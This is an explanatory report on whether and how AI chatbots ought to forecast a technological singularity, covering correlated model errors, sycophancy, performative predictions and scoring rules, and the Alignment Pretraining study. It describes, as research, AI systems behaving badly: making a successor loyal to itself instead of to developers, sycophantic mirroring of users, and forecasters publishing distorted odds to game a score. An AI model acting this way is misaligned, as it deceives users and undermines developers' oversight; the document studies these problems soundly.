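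Consulting several chatbots helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated questions in the previous section, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Part of the models' correlation is harmless. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of 70 points, even if 30% was the best possible estimate.

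The models Spiro tested are now old, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many newer models also make highly correlated predictions. Grok 4 was a partial exception, which made it especially useful when combined with other models. Models' estimates of existential risk also fall in a narrow range, and Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on this risk that doesn't exist among people.

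Even if chatbots' forecasts are correlated, their users won't necessarily come to agree, because a sycophantic chatbot gives different people different answers. Suppose every user moves 30% of the way from their own forecast towards the chatbot's. If the chatbot tells everyone 10%, each user's distance from 10% shrinks by 30%. If it instead answers halfway between 10% and the user's own forecast, so that someone who expects 50% hears 30%, the distance shrinks by only 15%. A chatbot that repeated each user's own forecast would leave opinions as far apart as before, and one that exaggerated each user's view would push them further apart.

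The experimental results are mixed, as we would expect from this calculation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, conversations with a chatbot made people's choices more alike across 30 tasks, although 82% of the experts consulted had predicted otherwise. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, opinions became slightly more varied after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. The deliberative polls on the same proposals had brought people's opinions closer together, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people who wrote advice after talking to a model reused some of its words, but the researchers found no convergence between participants.

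Repeated contact with a language model might have larger effects than one conversation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated artificial agents and a language model passing beliefs back and forth over many rounds. Views became less varied, and agents that began near the middle of the scale often ended near an extreme. The simulations included no people, and they assumed that models favour popular beliefs and that people trust models. These assumptions make convergence much more likely.

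Spiro looked for the effect among real forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers that models later gave, but no more than would be expected if both were approaching the truth. This is only weak evidence that chatbots had no influence, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its "after" forecasts also dated from as early as February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them.

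Convergence would be especially misleading in expert surveys. If panelists ask a chatbot about AGI before they answer, the median will still look like the combined judgment of hundreds of people, even though much of it may come from one model.

### The claim about "Something Big Is Happening"

Readers may also see a chatbot's forecast published under a person's name. In February 2026 an AI investor posted "Something Big Is Happening", a piece about AI progress, on the social network X. Stewartson (*AI could kill all humans!*, 2026) writes that the investor used a chatbot to write the post and that it got well over 100 million views.

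Stewartson gives no evidence that a chatbot wrote the post. He is a fierce critic of the AI industry and describes its warnings as "psyops", so his word isn't enough. The allegation is also vague. The investor might have asked a chatbot for an essay and posted the result, or might have written a draft and had a chatbot tidy the sentences. Readers would have received a model's predictions only in the first case. Drafts or a chat history could settle the matter, but the style of the post can't, because people who talk to chatbots pick up some of their wording.

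Even if the allegation is true, the view count doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. A warning can also reach that many people without a chatbot writing it. Stewartson gives 158 million views for a September post by Jacob Coxon, a software engineer who was resigning from Anthropic, and he doesn't suggest that a chatbot wrote that one.

### Forecasts that change their own odds

Coxon used the attention to call for international cooperation on AI. If governments act on such a warning, the disaster it describes becomes less likely. Researchers call a forecast a "performative prediction" when publishing it changes how likely the predicted event is.

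Suppose a trusted institute is about to publish a probability q that there will be a singularity by 2035. If the figure is high, investors put more money into AI, which makes an early singularity more likely. Suppose the true probability after publication is

f(q) = 0.04 + 0.6q

The event then has a 4% chance if the institute publishes 0%, a 34% chance if it publishes 50% and a 64% chance if it publishes 100%. A real forecast is unlikely to have this much influence, but a strong effect makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

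An honest institute wants to publish a probability, q, that will still be right after people have reacted to it. It needs q = 0.04 + 0.6q, so 0.4q = 0.04 and q = 10%, which is the only self-consistent forecast, or fixed point. The institute could also find it by trial and error. If it published 50%, the true probability would become 34%. Publishing 34% would lower it to 24.4%, and publishing 24.4% would lower it to 18.6%. Each revision removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10%.

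An institute that cares only about its expected Brier score (lower is better) would publish something else. The event happens with probability f(q), for a score of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − f(q), for a score of q². The expected score is therefore

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = f(q) − 2q·f(q) + q² = 0.04 + 0.52q − 0.2q²

The slope of this expression is 0.52 − 0.4q, which is positive for every q from 0 to 1. Raising the forecast therefore always worsens the expected score, and the institute does best by publishing 0%. Its expected score is then 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the honest 10%. The 0% forecast scores better because it makes the event less likely, and unlikely events are easier to score well on. Yet the event would still have a 4% chance, so the institute would know that its forecast was wrong.

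A harsher scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens. Under that rule the institute would publish about 1.4%, although the true chance would be about 4.8%.

Warnings can have the opposite effect and make the predicted event less likely. Let q be the published chance of a serious AI accident within five years, and suppose that higher figures lead governments to fund more safety testing, so that the actual chance is f(q) = 0.3 − 0.5q. A forecast of 0% prompts no testing and leaves the chance at 30%. If the institute publishes 30%, the chance falls to 15%, and critics may later call the institute alarmist because its warning reduced the risk. The self-consistent forecast is 20%. An institute seeking the best expected Brier score would minimise 0.3 − 1.1q + 2q² and publish 27.5%, which exaggerates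 the danger because the true chance would then be about 16%.

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, there can be several honest answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-consistent, meaning that publishing any one of them would make a run exactly that likely. If the newspaper began slightly below 60% and kept revising, it would end at 10%, and if it began slightly above, it would end at 90%, so a small difference in the first forecast could decide whether the bank survives.

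### What researchers have proved about such forecasts

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory for a model that developers repeatedly retrain on data its own predictions have changed. They proved that retraining settles at a stable point if the predictions influence the data weakly enough, relative to how sharply the scoring penalises errors. The singularity example meets this condition because its slope of 0.6 is less than 1, and its stable point is 10%. They also proved that a stable point has nearly the best possible score when the influence is weak. With an influence as strong as 0.6, the gap can be large. In the example, the stable point scores 0.09 and the best possible score is 0.04.

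Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could encourage honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that this guarantee usually assumes that forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that without this assumption, every strictly proper rule fails to give honest forecasts the best expected score in some situations, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent.

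They also proved limits on how dishonest a forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the published probability can differ from the true one by at most half the slope, which is 30 percentage points for a slope of 0.6 and one point for a slope of 0.02.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule must penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. No proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when a forecast covers three or more outcomes, such as a singularity before 2030, one between 2030 and 2035, and none by 2035.

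There are other ways to encourage honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a forecaster reaches a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly treating the current probability of the event as fixed and choosing the best forecast for it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Using the approach explored in the 2025 paper on conditional forecasts, the institute could publish one accident probability for a world in which governments pay for testing and another for a world in which they don't. Publication might still affect what governments do, but it would have much less effect on whether either number was right.

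### How closely a chatbot fits the theory

The theory assumes one public forecast, while a chatbot gives millions of private ones. A single answer has almost no effect on the date of the singularity. But users of the same model get similar answers, and some of those users are ministers, investors or AI researchers, so together the answers could have the same effect as one published forecast.

No one has measured the strength or even the direction of that combined effect. A forecast of an early singularity might lead countries to race for it, for the competitive reasons Vinge gave, or to agree on limits. If a published forecast of 10% would be accurate, and each percentage point added to it would raise the true chance by 0.02 points, publishing 20% would raise the true chance only to 10.2%. Even a forecaster optimizing only its expected Brier score would publish about 9.2%, close to the resulting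 true chance of about 10%.

Language models also mostly lack the incentive to manipulate. The dishonest forecaster in the theory knows how people will react and chooses its forecast accordingly. Developers train language models mainly on existing text, and often train forecasting systems on questions with known answers. A model's predictions can't change that text or those answers. The incentive could appear if a developer rewarded a model for its accuracy on live questions while large numbers of people acted on its forecasts.

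A single chatbot answer is much more likely to influence the outcome it predicts when the user controls that outcome. If a student asks, "Will I be working as a translator in 2035?" and the chatbot says that it's very unlikely, the student may choose another career, and the forecast then comes true partly because the chatbot gave it. The same model's answer about the singularity can affect the student's career in a similar way, though it hardly affects the singularity itself.

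### How forecasts enter the next model's training

Predictions about AI also become training text for later models. People post chatbots' answers online, as Shimabukuro did, and developers collect web pages for training. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that generative models retrained partly on their own output stabilize if the share of generated text is small enough.

Answers that settle down aren't necessarily accurate. Suppose the average estimate of existential risk from AI in human-written text is 6%, and post-training adds 2 points to whatever average a model has learned. The first model answers 8%. If half of the relevant text for each later model comes from its predecessor, the answers climb towards 10%, or towards 16% if the share is four fifths. Kauk found no such rise among newer models, but a small bias could grow this way without any new evidence.

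Training text may affect what models do as well as what they predict. A language model learns how an "AI assistant" behaves partly from texts about AI systems, many of which describe deception and rebellion. Turner proposed in 2025 that such texts could make a model more likely to be misaligned, that is, to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want. This hypothesis is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

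Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, and they differed only in the material about AI in their training text. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

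The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned. They based one scenario on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI system plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In that scenario, the model had to choose between doing the same and giving its successor the goals its developers wanted. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios.

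| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of bad AI do harm is weaker than the evidence that stories of good AI help. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The extra examples of bad AI also had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover. Removing text about AI made a clearer difference, but the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as alarming stories.

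Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and some of the differences between them survived. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. But the model with extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Citing work from 2025 on toxic training text, Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it. But some models that got the bad examples only late in their initial training stayed worse after post-training, so the timing seems to matter.

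Their post-training was also much simpler than a large developer's. It included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks or training on written principles such as Anthropic's constitution, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse by people. More thorough post-training might remove the remaining differences.

The results are also uncertain because the models were far smaller than today's leading ones and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They cite evidence that the influence of early training grows with a model's size and the amount of text, which would make the problem worse in large models, but they didn't test this. Having a model choose between two written options is also a poor substitute for observing what it does over a long task.

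The experiment provides even less evidence about forecasts of the singularity. Its documents showed AI systems making decisions, whereas a forecast such as "a 10% chance by 2035" contains no behaviour for a model to imitate. A chatbot's vivid account of how AI might escape human control is much closer to the documents that Tice and colleagues tested.

If such accounts turn out to affect later models, developers can respond without suppressing them. Adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Many of these examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Developers can also add them late in initial training. After post-training, a model trained on the examples throughout initial training made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 15% for a model given them only in the final 1% of that training.

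## Whether models should forecast: five ways to answer compared

A company could limit the influence of its chatbot's forecasts by telling the model not to share them. But whatever the model says instead will also influence people, if only by leaving them with the forecasts they have already heard. The table gives a possible reply to "Will there be a technological singularity by 2035?" under each of five policies. The survey results and Clark's opinion are real, and the other probabilities are invented.

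| Policy | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't make predictions about the singularity. Can I help with something else?" |
| Report the range of human views | "People disagree. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, provided it arrives this century. A 2025 survey had a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks the singularity has already begun." |
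| Reason from stated assumptions | "It depends mostly on whether AI takes over AI research. If AI is doing most of that work by 2030, I'd give a singularity by 2035 a 40% chance. If it isn't, I'd say 2.5%." |
| Give a forecast when asked | The model first reports human views, as above. If the user then asks for its own estimate, it adds: "About 10%, if you mean science moving too fast for people to follow. That's a rough guess, and it leans heavily on published forecasts." |
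| Volunteer a forecast | "Probably not. I'd put it at about 10%, though some people in the industry think it has already begun." |

### What each reply leaves out

A user whose chatbot declines learns nothing about the singularity and can't tell whether the model lacks evidence or its maker has banned the subject. Declining is at least honest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that AI systems should never lie and should withhold a response when necessary. But it also proposes that they keep the people they assist reasonably informed, and a model that won't even mention public surveys fails to do that.

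Reporting human views gives the user facts to check but little help in weighing them. Nobody can work out a probability for 2035 from "2050", "2030" and "already". The model can also mislead people through its choice of facts, even if every sentence is true. The sample reply would make the singularity sound imminent if it left out the 2026 survey, and decades away if it cited only that survey.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems may assert. It compares a system that sticks to easily verified statements to a "knowledgeable journalist" whom users can question about anything. It accepts that such a system could still cherry-pick, and suggests that users ask follow-up questions. Asking which forecasts the system left out would be useful, but only a user who already suspects a gap is likely to do so.

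Reasoning from assumptions lets users supply the assumption's probability themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030 gets 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2.5%, or about 21%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% gets about 6%. The model has still made two forecasts, the 40% and the 2.5%, and has chosen which assumption matters. Anyone who objects to models forecasting should therefore object to this reply too, although its parts are easier to inspect and reject than a single figure of 10%.

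The last two policies differ mainly in who receives the model's forecast. If the model waits for a request, users see what other people think first, and those who don't want a chatbot's opinion don't get one. If it volunteers the forecast, everyone who raises the subject hears its estimate of 10% before they have had a chance to think. A model that applied this policy broadly might bring up the singularity in unrelated conversations, such as one about a mortgage.

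Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests, which favours waiting until a user asks for a forecast. They also want Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. For example, a student about to borrow money for a translation degree would probably want to hear about machine translation. But that calls for a forecast about translators' jobs, which is much narrower than one about the singularity.

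### The case for giving a forecast

One argument appeals to honesty. A model that gives much the same probability whenever someone asks has something close to an opinion, so it deceives the user if it claims to have none.

The second premise is open to doubt because, as Kauk puts it, "model outputs are not beliefs". Evans and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by judging models on truthfulness (saying what is true) rather than honesty (saying what you believe), because outsiders can check truthfulness without deciding what a model believes. Researchers could test a model's claim that "I have no estimate" by asking it for one a hundred times. The claim would be false for practical purposes if the answers clustered around 10%, but reasonable if they ranged from 1% to 90%.

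Even if both premises are granted, they show only that honesty rules out feigned neutrality. A model can still honestly report other people's forecasts without giving its own. If it says "I'd rather not give my own estimate," it isn't denying that it has one, and Askell and colleagues count this kind of reticence as honest.

A more practical argument for forecasting is that people have to plan. Anyone who chooses a career or saves for retirement is already making an assumption about how fast AI will develop. A considered estimate is a better basis for those plans than an unexamined guess, so a model that has such an estimate should share it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that better predictions can lead to better actions, and that many people want forecasts of long-term issues such as the risks of AI progress.

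However, many plans barely depend on the exact probability. Suppose a year's pension payments gain the saver three units if life goes on as usual, and lose one unit if a singularity makes savings pointless. If the probability of a singularity is p, the expected gain is 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p, which is positive when p is below 75%. The saver should therefore keep paying whether the chatbot's forecast is 3%, 10% or 40%.

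Other decisions do depend on the probability of a singularity. If a government can spend one unit on a precaution that saves twelve units in the event of a singularity, it should pay when that probability is above 1/12, or about 8%. It should therefore pay at 10% but not at 5%, and no available test can show which figure is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that decision-makers ask instead how to prepare for a range of possible futures. For this government, that could mean looking for a cheaper version of the precaution, which would be worth buying even at 5% if it cost less than 0.6 units.

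Some people worry more about what users will hear if chatbots decline to forecast the singularity. Users will encounter forecasts anyway, many of them from executives and headline writers who sound very sure. They think a careful model should give its own forecast so that users have something to compare with these claims. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar argument. It says developers should tune AI systems to give accurate probabilities even when these contradict popular opinion, as a remedy for what it calls the "Galileo problem", the suppression of unpopular truths.

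This is a strong argument against declining, but a weaker one for giving a first-person forecast, because a model can respond to a confident headline by citing a survey. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how AI agents could help the public understand current and future events and point out errors in political debate, provided that developers ground them robustly in facts. A model can ground a survey median by linking to the report, but it has no such source to link to for its own estimate of 10%.

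Models may also repeat whichever opinion is expressed most forcefully, including the user's. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's instruction that Claude shouldn't automatically defer to official opinion, but says he still has to worry about some sycophancy and mirroring.

The remaining argument is that people can check a forecast later. They can add a probability for a clearly defined event to the model's track record, but an answer like "it's possible" can never turn out wrong, so it doesn't help them decide whether to trust the model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI systems to earn trust through such records, and suggests training a model on text in date order. The model would train on everything up to 2015, forecast 2016, train on text from 2016, and so on, so a single training run would produce a record covering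 many years.

A chatbot's answer in a private conversation adds nothing to such a record, because nobody collects and scores it. Developers can get the benefit of recorded forecasts without giving forecasts to users. A company could ask each new model the 2035 question a thousand times before release, publish the answers with the definition used, and still have its chatbot report only human views. Kauk's survey shows that this would cost very little.

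### The case against, and whether it applies to people too

Models learn from published forecasts, and Kauk concludes that the models' agreement on existential risk is unlikely to reflect independent judgment. On this view, a chatbot's forecast gives users no new evidence. Mike Masnick is harsher about chatbots' statements on AI in general, and considers interviews with them worthless as evidence.

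Human experts also read one another's forecasts, and an unoriginal estimate can still be useful. A doctor who has read all the trials of a drug can give a patient good advice without having run one. But people may count the same evidence twice. Someone who reads that experts give 10%, and then gets the same figure from a chatbot that learned it from those experts, may feel more confident for no good reason.

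*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that forecasting AIs from different organisations may independently reach similar forecasts, and that this could increase trust. This encourages double counting, because models that share training text and tend to make the same errors would agree even if they were wrong. Reporting surveys carries less risk of double counting, because the model presents the figures as the experts' own.

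The next objection is that a figure such as 10% is misleadingly precise. It suggests that 5% and 20% are wrong, when nobody has evidence that could distinguish between them. Evans and colleagues distinguish probabilistic claims from unconfident ones. "I have considered all the evidence, and the chance is exactly 10%" gives a probability but is very confident, since it implies that further evidence would hardly change the figure. "Roughly 10%, but I could easily be wrong, so look at other forecasts too" is unconfident. They suggest penalising overconfident statements on questions that nobody knows how to settle, and allowing sufficiently unconfident ones.

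With that wording, a model can give a number without much false precision. "Unlikely" wouldn't be better, because readers interpret it as very different numbers. Survey results also suggest false precision, arguably more so, since a median of 20.5% looks like a measurement. Evans and colleagues also warn that a model could add so many caveats that users ignore them, as they ignore terms of service. One sentence about how weak the evidence is would probably be more useful than six.

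Another objection is that nobody answers for a chatbot's mistakes. People have some reason to trust forecasters who can lose their reputation or their job. A model can lose neither, so on this view it shouldn't make forecasts that people will rely on. Evans and colleagues agree that the usual forms of accountability don't fit AI systems, but they propose new ones rather than asking the systems to stay silent. Institutions would certify systems before release and judge complaints afterwards. A system would break the rules if it made a statement that AI systems of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

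To assess a probability, the judges would compare the model's answer with their own best estimate and with the answers of a benchmark group of AI systems. Suppose the judges settle on 8% and the benchmark systems give 20%. A chatbot that gives 12% is closer to the judges' estimate than the benchmark systems are, so it isn't negligent, but one that gives 90% might be. The judges would have trouble agreeing on a figure for the singularity, so in practice they could probably punish only extreme confidence.

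Human forecasters seldom face consequences for such long-range mistakes either. Many of the researchers who tell a survey that AGI will arrive in 2050 will have retired by then, and no single person is responsible for the survey's median. Accountability is therefore a good reason to trust a weather forecaster over a chatbot, but it gives little reason to trust AI experts over chatbots on the 2035 question.

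The maker's financial interest is harder to dismiss. A company that profits from excitement about AI also trains the model that people consult, so the model's forecasts may amount to advertising. Stewartson is already suspicious of the industry's warnings about AI for similar reasons. Researchers have found mostly small biases in models' forecasts, but a company could introduce a larger one.

A good forecasting record would give little protection. Evans and colleagues point out that a system can be well calibrated overall and still mislead people about one carefully chosen statement. Suppose a model gives the true probability on 999 questions but gives the singularity 20% instead of the correct 10%. Its expected Brier score on that question rises by 0.1² = 0.01, and its average over all 1,000 questions rises by 0.00001, which is too little for a forecasting tournament to detect.

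Reporting survey results doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Some of the AI researchers surveyed work for AI companies, and others depend on the field's success for funding. A company can also train its chatbot to lead with whichever survey suits the company. This may be harder to detect than a biased forecast, because critics can compare one model's 10% with another's 20% but have no obvious way to measure bias in the choice of surveys.

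The objection about scale applies least to individual experts. A professor who is wrong about 2035 misleads a few students, whereas a popular chatbot can mislead millions of people. Askell and colleagues accept that people can reasonably depend on a source they can't check themselves, such as a good encyclopedia, if their trust responds to how reliable it is. Users can't yet adjust their trust in chatbots this way on questions such as what will happen by 2035, because nobody knows how reliable the chatbots' answers are.

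On the other hand, scale multiplies the benefit of a good answer as much as the harm of a bad one. Scale also matters when models report human views, because if every chatbot opens with the same survey, the whole public starts from that survey's median. The objection about scale is strongest against volunteering a forecast, which would give the number to millions of people who didn't ask for it.

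### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, thinks the problem is how companies train AI. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), he says most of today's AI is trained "to act like us, to imitate, to please". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own.

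*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would first rewrite the model's training text so that every claim has a source. "The singularity has begun" would become "Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun", which is true whether or not he was right. If people filled the internet with pages calling the Earth flat, an ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make it. It would likewise learn about websites, not the singularity, from the many pages that misreported Dario Amodei's forecast. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the aim as finding out what an AI believes instead of what a human would say.

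Developers would also never reward the system for what happens as a result of its predictions. This removes an incentive to manipulate people, but an accurate forecast still has to account for its own effect on the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the system what the probability of an event would be if it answered q, for many values of q. For the imaginary institute in the previous section, the system would report the true probability that would result from publishing each figure. A person could then publish 10%, the figure that stays correct after publication. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

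Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system could instead predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. That might work for an election, but it suits the singularity poorly. A powerful predictor that scientists used every day would speed up science, so a forecast that ignored its influence would leave out one of the causes of the singularity.

Scientist AI might not answer the 2035 question for ordinary users. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a safe public version should refuse questions about the behaviour of agents, mainly to stop people from asking what an expert would do to make something dangerous. Whether there is a singularity by 2035 depends heavily on what companies and governments do, so a strict filter might block the question for everyone except approved researchers or officials, who might get a probability.

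LawZero has published a mathematical argument that, given certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, so an honest forecast for 2035 could still be badly wrong. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, also reports criticisms that the design may be less technically solid in practice than it sounds and that it may arrive too late to matter. Timing is a particular concern for forecasting the singularity, because the predictor would have to be ready before it happens.

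### Different users

The right reply may depend on who is asking, but a model should give every user the same probability. If it tells an anxious user 3% and an excited one 30%, at least one of those forecasts is bad. The model can reasonably vary whether it offers a number, when it offers one and how much it explains. It usually can't verify what users say about themselves, so no policy should do much harm if the model misjudges who is asking.

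OpenAI allows its rules to vary with a user's age. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for 13- to 17-year-olds that can guide users through the steps when they ask for a quick answer. Reasoning from assumptions would suit this approach well for a school project on the singularity, because the student can change the numbers and see how the result changes.

If a 13-year-old asks because a video frightened them, the model could instead say that experts in a large 2026 survey thought such an enormous change unlikely even by 2040. It could then suggest talking to a parent or teacher, in line with OpenAI's commitment to encourage offline relationships. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT should not imply to teenagers that it has feelings, which rules out "I'm worried about it too" but probably allows "my estimate is about 10%."

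**A distressed user.** Askell and colleagues give the example of a person with a difficult medical diagnosis who wants to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work. Claude may need to gently find out what the person wants to know. Someone who can't sleep because of AI may be in a similar position, so volunteering a probability of extinction would be unkind. Refusing to give one when asked could be worse, since the user may conclude that it is terrible. The model also can't honestly promise that everything will be fine.

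*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that conditional forecasts can reduce fatalism by showing how particular measures would lower the chance of catastrophe. Such a forecast might help someone who feels powerless, but it could also keep an anxious person awake recalculating the odds. No study seems to have compared how these replies affect distressed people.

**A journalist** may turn one reply into a headline that millions of people read, so the range of human views, with links, is usually the most useful answer. If the journalist asks for the model's own forecast, the model should put the definition and the uncertainty in the same sentence as the number, where an editor is less likely to cut them. Mowshowitz thinks people who share a model's output should name the model and ideally include the prompt. A journalist reporting a forecast should also ask more than once and report the spread.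 Even then, "AI believes there is a 10% chance" would be a poor headline, because the number describes what one model tends to answer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that leaders put questions such as "When will superintelligence be created?" to forecasting AIs, particularly in a crisis. But officials have the least time to check an answer during a crisis, and a single date is hard to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises linking forecasts to strategic choices, so a policymaker would do better to ask how the risk changes if the government requires safety testing, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Policymakers can also consider the model's own probability alongside other estimates, provided their advisers didn't get those estimates from the same model.

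**A forecasting product.** Customers pay for a forecast, so declining to give a number would defeat the purpose. These products can require much more of a model than a chatbot user does. The prompt reproduced in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) gives the model the exact criteria for settling the question. It asks how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. The model must then explain why its forecast isn't higher or lower and what would change it, and only then give a number from 0 to 100. The 2035 question has no criteria for settling it, so a good product would ask the customer to define "singularity" before answering.

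People also make many of the decisions behind such a product. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of competitors in an AI forecasting tournament, describes their work on the bots' research, reasoning and evaluation. A company that sells these forecasts can publish its track record and name the people who designed the system, so customers at least know who is responsible for a bad forecast.
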